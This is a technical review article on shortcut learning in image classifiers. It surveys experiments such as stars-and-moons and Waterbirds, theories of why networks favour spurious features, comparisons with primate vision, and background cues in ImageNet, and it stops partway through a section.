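# Shortcut learning in deep networks and the gap between machine and biological object recognition

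## What is a shortcut, and how does it differ from the intended solution?

Shortcut learning occurs when a model solves its training task with a rule other than the one its designers intended. The rule works on data like the training data but fails when some incidental regularity changes. Researchers have found shortcut learning in fields including medical imaging, language processing and game playing. Object recognition, the task of naming what a picture shows, particularly interests them because they can compare models with people and monkeys doing the same task. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many such failures under this name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and illustrated them with a toy experiment.

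In one experiment, a small, fully connected three-layer network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but when location no longer predicted category, its accuracy fell to chance. It had sorted the pictures by location, whereas people sort them by shape. A rule can be easy for a network to learn without being especially simple to state. Here, neither height nor side predicts the category alone, so the network has to combine them.

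The test with the old arrangement is an independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) test, because its images come from the same distribution as the training images. The test with the new arrangement is an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, because its images differ systematically from the training images.

Geirhos and colleagues use the two tests to sort decision rules, which map images to labels, into nested sets. The outermost set contains every possible rule. Most of these are useless, such as "answer star whenever there is a white pixel", which fails because moons have white pixels too. The next set contains the rules that fit the training images. Some of these, such as a lookup table of the training set, fail on new images, which is ordinary overfitting. A smaller set also passes the i.i.d. test. In the toy task, it contains at least three rules: classify by shape, by location,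 or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The innermost set is the intended solution, which also passes o.o.d. tests. A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails the o.o.d. test. The property it relies on is the shortcut feature (here, location), and the property the designers had in mind is the intended feature (here, shape). Papers also call them the spurious and core features.

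A larger i.i.d. test does not help to distinguish the shape rule from the location rule. In the training distribution, every star is in a star position and every moon is in a moon position, so the two rules give the same answer for every image the distribution can produce. An i.i.d. test draws its images from that same distribution, so both rules get the same score whether the test has ten images or ten million. Their answers differ only on images that the distribution never produces.

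Exact ties like this are rare in real tasks, but near-ties are common. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with about equal i.i.d. accuracy. They retrained production-grade systems for photographs, medical images, text and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The retrained models had similar i.i.d. scores but differed more on stress tests, which probe specific behaviours. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a harsher case, in which the shortcut feature carries information about the label that the intended feature lacks. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photograph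 does not show, in which case the i.i.d. test favours the shortcut, because the model with the best possible i.i.d. accuracy has to use the ink.

### Who decides what is intended

Nothing in the star-and-moon images makes shape the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". They add that for complex problems it is mostly impossible to write down, which is why people use machine learning for them.

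Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, studied how researchers decide that a correlation is spurious. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but only 12 of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang coded used that criterion. More often, papers objected that the correlation does not carry over to new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80), or is not one a person would use (53). A paper could count more than once. These standards can conflict. For example, a diagnostic system that picks up a real sign of disease no radiologist uses would fail the standard of human use but pass the others.

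Two of Bell and Wang's criticisms apply to the nested sets. First, relevance often depends on the list of labels. A photograph of an angler holding a tench counts as a picture of a tench, with the angler as irrelevant surroundings, because the list has an entry for the fish and none for the angler. Second, no rule can generalize to every conceivable distribution, because any correlation is reversed in some distribution, so "fails on o.o.d. tests" is meaningful only once the tests are specified.

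Attempts to define shortcuts formally have not removed the need for that choice. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three notions of a shortcut in use: a feature that fails under changed conditions, one with no causal link to the label, and one that tiny adversarial changes to the image can disrupt. Their own definition compares two features at a time, using pairs of images. The score for each pair starts at 1 if the model gives both images the same answer and 0 if not, then drops by 1 if the true labels are the same.

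In the stars and moons example, two stars, one in a star position and one in a moon position, differ in location but not in shape. Their labels match but the location-based network's answers don't, so the pair scores 0 − 1 = −1. A star and a moon that are both in star positions differ in shape but not in location. Their labels differ but the network's answers match, so the pair scores 1 − 0 = +1. Location is a shortcut relative to shape if the first kind of pair has the lower average score, and the strength of the bias is half the difference between the two averages. Here that is (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, the maximum. A network that classified by shape would score 0 on both kinds of pair. The training set contains neither kind, so computing the measure requires images from outside it.

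Li and colleagues prove that, under this definition, any classifier with an accuracy between zero and 100% has some shortcut relative to the core feature. The "feature" that satisfies the definition can be the classifier's own list of answers, mistakes included, so a few random errors count as a shortcut just as systematic reliance on the background does. Researchers who work on images mostly use a less elegant procedure, in which they state what the model should use and build a test where that feature and a competing one point to different answers.

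### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each label. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which for one image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss falls as p rises, from 2.3 at p = 0.1 to 0.11 at p = 0.9. An optimiser, usually a variant of stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss on one small batch of images at a time. Because the loss depends only on p and not on how the network arrived at it, a correct answer based on location lowers the loss as much as an equally confident one based on shape.

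When several solutions fit the training data equally well, the one a network learns depends on its inductive bias. This term covers everything apart from the data that makes a learner favour one solution over another, including the architecture, the loss, the optimiser and any artificial alterations of the training images. These factors often favour the shortcut, but the toy task shows that an architecture can also rule one out. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position, so it responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever it occurs. Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented the network from taking the location shortcut. It could still have counted white pixels. The vision transformer, the other common architecture, has fewer built-in assumptions about how images are organised. It cuts the image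 into patches, attaches information about each patch's position, and lets every patch draw on every other from the first layer on.

Many of the networks in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs from 2009 whose standard version has 1,000 classes. In 2012 a deep network that learned its own features beat the hand-designed methods of the time on ImageNet, and for some years the field more or less equated progress on ImageNet with progress in computer vision. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, an essay by three of the researchers behind the star-and-moon experiment, points out that a model can score high on ImageNet without identifying the foreground object, because the background or the texture is often enough.

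### Waterbirds, a shortcut made to order

It is hard to know how accurately a classifier could label natural photographs from the background alone. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) therefore built a dataset in which they controlled the background. They divided photographs of birds into waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) and landbirds, then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background and 5% on the other. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure performance on them.

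Label and background together define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among them. Two hypothetical classifiers show why this measure is needed. One uses only the background, while the other uses only the bird and classifies 90% of images correctly in every group. The group shares in the table follow from the 56 images and the 95% rule.

| | Share of training images | Background classifier | Bird classifier |
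|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | about 73% | 100% | 90% |
| Waterbird on water | about 22% | 100% | 90% |
| Landbird on water | about 4% | 0% | 90% |
| Waterbird on land | about 1% | 0% | 90% |
| Average, weighted as in training | | 95% | 90% |
| Average, groups weighted equally | | 50% | 90% |
| Worst group | | 0% | 90% |

An i.i.d. test set contains the groups in the same proportions as the training set, so the classifier that relies on the background would score five points higher on it than the one that relies on the bird.

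Trained networks fall between these extremes. Sagawa and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on Waterbirds in the standard way. After one pass through the training images, its average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, was 93.8%, and its accuracy on the worst group was 6.7%. With further training, the average rose by 3.5 points to 97.3%, while the worst group rose by 53 points to 60.0%. If that group is the waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the training data, its 40% error rate lowers the average by less than half a percentage point (0.4 × 1.2%). The later network also classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it had not learned a rule that reliably covered new exceptions.

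Researchers still use the benchmark to test models that learn from images together with text. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, trained a single layer on top of CLIP, a widely used model of this type, and left CLIP's own weights unchanged. When 95% of the training birds appeared on their matching background, average accuracy was 79.8% and worst-group accuracy was 61.6%. (Their test weights the groups equally, so the 79.8% is not comparable with the 97.3% above.) When all of them did, worst-group accuracy fell to 24.5%. This last condition matches the stars and moons example, because background and bird predict the label equally well and nothing in the training images favors the bird. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, swapped the scene behind the same bird and found that this shifted the confidence of models they had not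 trained on Waterbirds.

Bell and Wang object that the irrelevance of the background in Waterbirds is only an assumption. They have a point, because a birdwatcher with a poor view of something floating on a lake is right to take the lake into account. The dataset measures departures from a stipulated solution. Its advantage over well-known natural cases, such as cows on beaches and hospital markers on X-rays, is that the intended solution is explicit and the background of every image is known.

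### Shortcuts in animals, and the primate visual system

Psychologists encountered the same problem in animals long before deep networks existed. Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s, appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen concluded that no trickery was involved. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when blinders blocked his view. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been responding to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and expression as his taps approached the right number. The blinders in effect turned the i.i.d. test of his ordinary performances into an o.o.d. test.

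Geirhos and colleagues tell a second story, about rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by subtle differences in the colour of its walls. This was surprising because rats have crude colour vision at best. In fact they were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. The only source given is a personal communication from Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, which he confirmed by email in 2019. The story is therefore much less well documented than that of Hans, and is better taken as an illustration than as evidence.

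Animals can learn shortcuts too, but primates are very good at recognising objects across changes that cause networks to make errors, and their visual system is the usual point of comparison. Object recognition relies on the ventral stream, a chain of cortical areas that runs from V1, the first to receive signals from the eyes, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape* outlines a progression from neurons in V1, which respond to short lines at particular angles, to neurons towards the front of IT, which respond to whole objects or faces. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, attribute rapid recognition to a largely feedforward cascade through these areas, in which signals mostly run in one direction, as in a standard convolutional network. They also wrote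 that the algorithm behind it was still little understood.

People and macaques recognize objects with high accuracy even when an image is shown for less than a tenth of a second. According to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, responses in IT distinguish one object from another while tolerating changes in position, size, pose and background. This tolerance is only partial. Geirhos and colleagues note that people respond faster when an object appears where they expect it, but that removing the context affects their answers much less than a network's.

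## Why does training settle on shortcuts when a better feature is available?

In Waterbirds, the bird predicts the label more reliably than the background does, yet the standard network relied heavily on the background. Reliability alone can't explain which feature a network uses. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it. In their terms, a shortcut is more available but less predictive than the intended feature.

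### Predictivity and availability

To change one property without the other, they generated artificial data. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, s for the shortcut feature and c for the intended feature. Within each class, both numbers follow normal distributions with variance 1. Each number's mean is positive in the +1 class and the same distance below zero in the −1 class. The sign of either number therefore predicts the label, and does so more accurately when the means are further from zero. It is right 90% of the time with means of ±1.28 and 85% of the time with means of ±1.04. Within each class, s and c have a correlation of 0.6.

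Hermann and colleagues gave s and c each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. They multiplied each direction by its number and by an amplification factor, then added the two results to get the network's input. Doubling a feature's amplification factor doubles its size in the input but doesn't change its predictivity. In some experiments, they also made a feature harder to recover by passing it through layers of a random nonlinear network.

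Some use of the shortcut is legitimate here, because two imperfect clues can be better than one. When s is right 85% of the time and c 90%, the standard formula for two normal classes gives s about 0.4 times the weight of c in the best possible classifier (the Bayes-optimal classifier). Hermann and colleagues therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on s minus that of the Bayes-optimal classifier. They measured reliance on a grid of 900 points that evenly covers the combinations of s and c, as the agreement of a classifier's decisions with the sign of s minus their agreement with the sign of c. A classifier that uses only s scores +1, and one that uses only c scores −1.

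When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the one that was amplified more. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the intended feature, and one network had a bias of 0.53. The bias grew with the number of layers when the shortcut was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the intended feature. It was also larger in networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, or tanh units, which squash values along an S-shaped curve, than in linear networks, which had little bias.

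The linear result has a simple explanation. A linear model can undo any amplification by shrinking the matching weight. Where the two classes overlap, as they do here, its best-fitting boundary stays in the same place however large the shortcut is. (The argument fails when the classes don't overlap, which matters below.)

Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours encoded s and c and whose sizes varied. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the 50-layer network from the Waterbirds experiment, relied too much on the larger shape. At a size ratio of 4, it did so even when the larger shape was less predictive. This may partly explain why backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object, have so much influence.

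They then trained a ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird's predictivity stayed at 99% while the background's varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much faster than it would for a Bayes-optimal classifier. They concluded that the background is more available than the bird. By itself, this inference is nearly circular, because the only evidence of availability is the excess use that availability is meant to explain. Their interventions provide further evidence. Accuracy on the mismatched birds rose when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

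As a network's hidden layers grow wider, individual weights move less during training, and in the limit the network behaves like a fixed similarity function that compares each new input with the training inputs. Theorists call this function the neural tangent kernel and the limit the kernel regime. Hermann and colleagues proved that in this regime a linear two-layer network has no bias towards the more available feature, but a ReLU network does. The ReLU network favours the more available feature whenever that feature's amplification multiplied by its class mean is larger than the same product for the other feature. With class means of 1.04 for the shortcut and 1.28 for the intended feature, the network favours the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is about 1.24 times that of the intended feature.

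That theorem establishes the direction of the bias but little about its size. It compares how sensitive the network's output is to rescaling each feature, and the two sensitivities first differ at the ninth derivative. The proof also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that the examples of each class lie close together. The theorem therefore doesn't establish Hermann and colleagues' claim that shortcut bias is an "inevitable consequence" of nonlinear architectures.

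### Simplicity bias

Besides amplification, a feature's availability depends on the complexity of the rule that connects it to the label, which Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They defined this complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. Their simple feature is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separates them. Their complex feature is a number whose range is divided into five bands, or slabs, that alternate between the two classes, so separating them takes four cuts. Either feature predicts the label perfectly.

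To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. In the most striking case, the data contained one simple feature and 249 complex ones. The network still separated the two classes perfectly when they shuffled all 249 complex features at once, but did no better than chance when they shuffled the simple one. Networks reached 100% accuracy with the complex features once the simple one was removed, so a lack of capacity or data had not kept them from learning those features.

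In an image version of the experiment, each input was a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset stacked on top of a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. Four standard convolutional networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of the architectures could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

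In these experiments, the networks could ignore the complex features without losing accuracy on data like the training data. Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature unreliable by placing 10% of the examples in a narrow zone where it carried no information, which limited the accuracy achievable from that feature alone to 95%. Every complex feature, now with seven bands, still predicted the label perfectly. Even so, the networks made no use of the complex features and reached only 94–95% accuracy on test data from the same distribution as the training data. Their training accuracy was 98% or higher, so they had memorised many of the ambiguous examples instead of learning a rule that covered them.

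The unused feature may still leave a trace inside the network. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digit-and-photograph task and analyses networks through their spectrum, which ranks the directions in which they act most strongly. Taking the top-ranked directions as the features, it finds that networks generally do pick up information from the photograph. Shah and colleagues had measured only whether changing the photograph changed the output. A network can encode something that has no influence on its output, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

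There is also no agreed meaning of "simple". Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists definitions based on linear pieces, low frequencies, the number of parameters a model needs, how well a linear readout can recover the feature before training, and the length of the shortest program that computes it. Paren's own experiments use parity, where the label depends on whether an odd or even number of bits in a hidden subset are on. No single bit predicts the label, and longer strings make the subset harder to find. Transformers coped better with noisy features but had trouble with complex ones, while plain fully connected networks showed the opposite pattern. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and stronger regularisation, which could also explain the difference. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add that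 the balance between simple and complex features depends on the amount of data, because a complex rule must shorten the description of the labels by enough to offset its own longer description.

### Gradient starvation

A preference for simple features explains which feature a network learns first, but not why training then stops before the network learns the others. The cross-entropy loss is part of the reason.

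With two classes, let the margin m be the network's output multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), so m is positive when the answer is right. The network's probability for the correct label is p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the loss −ln p equals ln(1 + e^(−m)). Its derivative with respect to m is −(1 − p). Each image's contribution to the update of a weight is therefore proportional to 1 − p, multiplied by how much a small change in that weight changes the image's margin. For an image that the network already classifies correctly with 99% confidence, the factor 1 − p is only 0.01, whether the confidence comes from a shortcut or a better feature.

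Suppose a shortcut matches the label on 95% of the images and the intended feature matches on all of them. Let p be the probability the network gives to the correct label, so that each image pulls the network towards the intended feature with strength 1 − p. At the start p is 0.5 on every image, and so is the pull. If the network then learns only the shortcut, its loss is lowest when p is 0.95 on the images where the shortcut is right and 0.05 on the exceptions. The average pull towards the intended feature is then 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, less than a fifth of its starting value, and half of it comes from the 5% of images that are exceptions. In general the average pull is 2ε(1 − ε), where ε is the share of exceptions. If there are no exceptions, p keeps rising towards 1 and the pull falls towards zero.

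*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in a setting where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues developed the idea further in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They illustrated it with points in a plane that belong to two curved, interlocking classes. A network with 500 hidden units normally learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the classes slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate them, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

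Their formal version applies in the kernel regime. They break the network's behaviour on the training set into perpendicular directions, call each direction a feature, and give each a strength. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if increasing the strength of feature 1 lowers the network's final response to feature 2. Their proof that this happens covers only a binary task with two features of unequal strength whose learning is weakly coupled, meaning that the same examples carry both. Hermann and colleagues point out that "strength" mixes predictivity with availability, so the result can't show which of the two causes the starvation.

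Gradient starvation is harmful only if the dominant feature no longer predicts the label in the test data. If it still does, ignoring weaker features can protect a network from overfitting, as Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge.

### Margins and memorised exceptions

Training can settle on a shortcut even when exceptions in the training data maintain some pull towards the intended feature. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the shortcut z equals y 90% of the time. Each input has 300 entries: 10z, then y, then 298 entries of random noise with variance 1. A perfect classifier needs only one weight, on the second entry, because that entry is the label.

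Puli and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 such examples. It reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40%, which is worse than guessing, on test data where z matched y only 10% of the time. It got about 90% of the test examples right where the shortcut held and about 30% where it didn't. The model had fitted the training exceptions using their noise, which doesn't help with new examples. It had fewer weights than training examples, so an excess of parameters doesn't explain the failure. The shortcut also adds no information that y lacks.

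Their explanation starts from a known property of the cross-entropy loss. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, the loss has no minimum, because larger weights always reduce it further. The weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Using a feature with large values adds little to this sum, because a small weight on it produces a large margin.

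When only one of the 1,000 examples is an exception, the shortcut can require much smaller weights than the better feature. The second solution in the table classifies the exception correctly by adding noise weights that point along that example's own noise. The squared length of its 298 noise values is about 298, so noise weights with a squared length of 4/298 ≈ 0.013 are enough to raise the exception's margin from −1 to +1.

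| | Intended feature alone | Shortcut plus memorised noise |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the shortcut entry (±10) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Weight on the intended entry (±1) | 1 | 0 |
| Squared length of the noise weights | 0 | 0.013 |
| Margin on the exception | 1 | 1 |
| Margin on the other 999 examples | 1 | 1, give or take 0.12 |
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | 0.023 |

The noise weights barely change the margins on the other examples, whose noise points in unrelated directions. Some of these margins fall slightly below 1, and correcting them takes somewhat larger weights. Even if the worst of the 999 falls by four standard deviations, weights with a sum of squares below 0.05 are enough. The maximum-margin solution's sum of squares can't be larger than that, so its weight on the intended entry is at most about 0.22, and most of the margin on ordinary examples has to come from the shortcut.

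Puli and colleagues prove more generally that, with high probability, the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the intended feature. The result holds when the training set is large enough, fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, the shortcut's scale is large enough, and the number of dimensions is at least a constant times k ln(3n), where k is the number of exceptions and n is the number of examples.

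This explanation probably doesn't cover their own experiment. With about 100 exceptions, the memorised noise in the simple construction would add about 100 × 0.013 = 1.3, which is more than the total for the intended solution. The theorem's k ln(3n) is about 800 but there are only 300 dimensions, so the theorem would apply only if its unspecified constant were small. Gradient descent also approaches the maximum-margin direction very slowly. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model may still have been affected by its early training, when the average pull on the shortcut's weight was 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 times the pull on the intended one. The experiment shows a linear model relying on a shortcut, and the theorem shows that the margin can cause this, but the margin may not be the main cause in that run.

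Hermann and colleagues found linear models nearly unbiased, unlike the linear model in Puli and colleagues' example, because the data differ. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the classes overlap, so the linear model has one best boundary, and the scale of the features doesn't affect it. In Puli and colleagues' example, the classes separate perfectly, so many boundaries fit, and the scale of the features determines which one the model learns. Puli and colleagues also prove that when there are fewer dimensions than examples, a linear classifier that gives every training example the same margin must use the intended feature alone. This is the idea behind their margin-control losses.

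### A linear shortcut beside an XOR rule

Linear models and the kernel regime leave out the learning of new features in the hidden layers, which is part of what makes networks useful. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied this process in two-layer networks that start from very small weights. They proved that early in training the neurons with any real influence cluster around a few directions, and that the number of these directions doesn't grow with the width of the network. They also showed that simplicity bias becomes stronger late in training, though this result covers one kind of data and relies on an assumption about convergence that they checked only by experiment.

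In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) add a shortcut to this kind of problem. Each input is a list of d entries, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither entry alone helps predict the label. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction ε of the examples. The remaining entries are noise. They train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network on fresh batches of examples with cross-entropy loss.

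Their theorem concerns a near-perfect shortcut, where ε shrinks faster than 1/ln d as the dimension d grows. If the network is wide enough, its initial weights small enough and its batches large enough, then with high probability training ends with accuracy close to 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and close to 0% on the exceptions. This takes about as many training steps as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR when there is no shortcut.

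The proof divides training into three stages:

- A very short stage brings the signs of each neuron's incoming shortcut weight and its outgoing weight into agreement, so that the neuron supports the shortcut rule.
- The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow by a similar factor at each step, but the constant push added to that growth is smaller by a factor of about √d, or 10 when there are 100 dimensions. By the end of this stage the network's answers follow the shortcut on nearly all inputs.
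- For the rest of training, the margins on ordinary examples are large, so the growth of the shortcut slows down. The growth of the XOR weights falls off exponentially as those margins rise. This is gradient starvation, now proved for a network that learns its own features.

The shrinking share of exceptions matters only in the last stage. With a fixed share, the shortcut weights can overshoot and then start to decline because the exceptions counteract them. In simulations with 100 dimensions and a large enough ε, several neurons learned the XOR rule at around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly, though other neurons still carried the shortcut.

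LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate the delay with an idealised single neuron that has already settled on the shortcut. Its XOR weight grows at a rate of 2ε(1 − ε) × ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the share of examples that are exceptions. The term 2ε(1 − ε) is the same leftover pull as in the starvation example above. The rate is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions and 0.014 when 0.1% are, so the delay is roughly thirty times as long in the second case. Whether a network stays on a shortcut can therefore depend on when training stops. The full theorem does not cover a fixed share of exceptions, as in Waterbirds and most real datasets.

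### Kernel eigenfunctions and weight norms

In several accounts from 2026, researchers look for one quantity that would identify the shortcut in advance. In the kernel regime, the eigenvalue is a natural candidate. An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across the data that the kernel only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. With a squared-error loss, the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue κ shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. If the shortcut's eigenvalue is ten times that of the intended feature, 63% of the error along the intended feature remains when training has removed 99% of the error along the shortcut.

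Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked this out for linear networks and clustered data. Clusters with more examples produce larger eigenvalues, so the network first learns a feature that most images share. Li and colleagues reach a related conclusion from the variance of the raw pixels. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the label 90% of the time, and found that colour accounted for about 25% of the variation in the images. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, also in the kernel regime, that the shortcut grows faster early in training if it is stronger than the intended feature, even after its strength is discounted for the examples where it misleads. The factor of 8 in the linear example is a case of the same rule.

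Lim and colleagues also analyse the bias that remains after training has converged. If the cluster centres are perpendicular to one another and lie at distance 1 from the origin, training with a squared-error loss gives each cluster's direction a weight of π/(v + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the variance within clusters. For shares of 95% and 5% and a variance of 1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.048, a ratio of ten to one. With a variance of 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.83, and the imbalance almost disappears. Lim and colleagues therefore object to the assumption of tightly packed classes in the theory of Hermann and colleagues, because that assumption removes a source of bias that real images have.

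The maximum-margin effect can't be the only cause of shortcut learning. Penalising large outputs is one way to stop a network from maximising its margins. Lim and colleagues also prove that as this penalty becomes very strong, a linear network trained with cross-entropy approaches the same decision boundary as one trained with squared error, and that boundary still tilts towards the larger clusters. This is consistent with the equal-margin theorem of Puli and colleagues, which uses data where one entry equals the label exactly. When the intended feature varies within each class, no linear rule based on it can give all examples the same margin.

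Lim and colleagues' evidence from real photographs is weaker. In a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds and on portraits of celebrities, labels based on the shortcut aligned better with the leading eigenvectors than the true labels did. But they chose those shortcut labels by hand after looking at the network's predictions, so the result describes what the network had learned and is a poor test of whether eigenvalues could have predicted it.

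Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, explain shortcuts by the size of the weights instead. They assume that the shortcut solution needs larger weights than the intended one, so weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, slowly moves the network away from the shortcut. The delay is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the two solutions' squared weight norms. Puli and colleagues give an example where the shortcut solution has the smaller weights, so weight decay would favour it. They report that the shortcut persisted under this kind of penalty. Either solution can have the larger weights, depending on how large the shortcut is in the input and how many exceptions the network has to memorise. Truong and Truong are themselves inconsistent about which does, because they define the shortcut as having the larger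 norm, but their argument that training reaches it first assumes that it has the smaller one.

Their experiments give the proposal little support. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured borders and tested them on photographs without borders. Accuracy was 78.2% when the border matched the class half the time during training, but 10.2%, about chance for ten classes, when it always matched. Every account in this section would predict that drop. The more specific prediction, that the delay is inversely proportional to the amount of weight decay, failed. The weakest decay, which should leave the network relying on the shortcut, gave 58–69% accuracy without borders, compared with 55–58% at the intermediate settings, where the network should move away from the shortcut. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 10% at every setting.

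### Which accounts conflict

Most of these explanations are compatible because they concern different stages of training. Size, frequency and simplicity give a feature its early lead, which corresponds to large eigenvalues in the kernel regime. Starvation then slows the learning of features the network hasn't yet learned. The margin and the variance within clusters affect the final solution.

The theoretical results differ on whether the network learns the intended feature late or keeps it suppressed. In the kernel regime with squared error, each eigenfunction converges independently at its own rate, so with enough training the network would learn the intended feature as far as the data allow. With cross-entropy, a stronger shortcut can reduce the network's final response to the intended feature. The XOR results suggest that the outcome depends on the share of examples that are exceptions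 to the shortcut. In the Waterbirds run of Sagawa and colleagues, performance on the worst group improved greatly with further training, which looks more like a delay. But that network had already learned about birds from ImageNet, and none of the theorems accounts for such pretraining.

None of the proofs covers a deep network of realistic width trained on photographs. They concern linear models, networks with one hidden layer, or networks in the kernel regime, where the hidden layers hardly change during training. In all of them, the shortcut and the intended feature correspond to a few entries, directions or clusters in the input. A bird in a photograph doesn't correspond to anything so fixed in the pixels, so a network has to build a representation of it over many layers, and nobody can yet calculate how available that representation will be. The closest thing to a forecast comes from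 Hermann and Lampinen (2020), who gave networks two equally predictive image features. The networks usually came to represent the one that a linear readout could recover best before training.

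## Which shortcuts have been found in image datasets?

Theory predicts little about shortcuts in real photographs, so researchers find them by testing. Some tests check whether a dataset contains a cue, meaning something other than the object that predicts the label. The cue is present if a classifier that is given only the cue does better than guessing. Other tests check whether a particular model relies on the cue. Researchers change the cue in the test images, leave the object as it is, and see whether the model's answers change. A model can fail to use a cue that would help it, so finding a cue in a dataset doesn't prove that a model relies on it.

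### Backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested whether the backgrounds of ImageNet images predict their labels. They sorted part of the dataset into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. They then hid each object behind a rectangle, so that its outline wasn't visible, and trained networks on what remained. These networks classified roughly 40–50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

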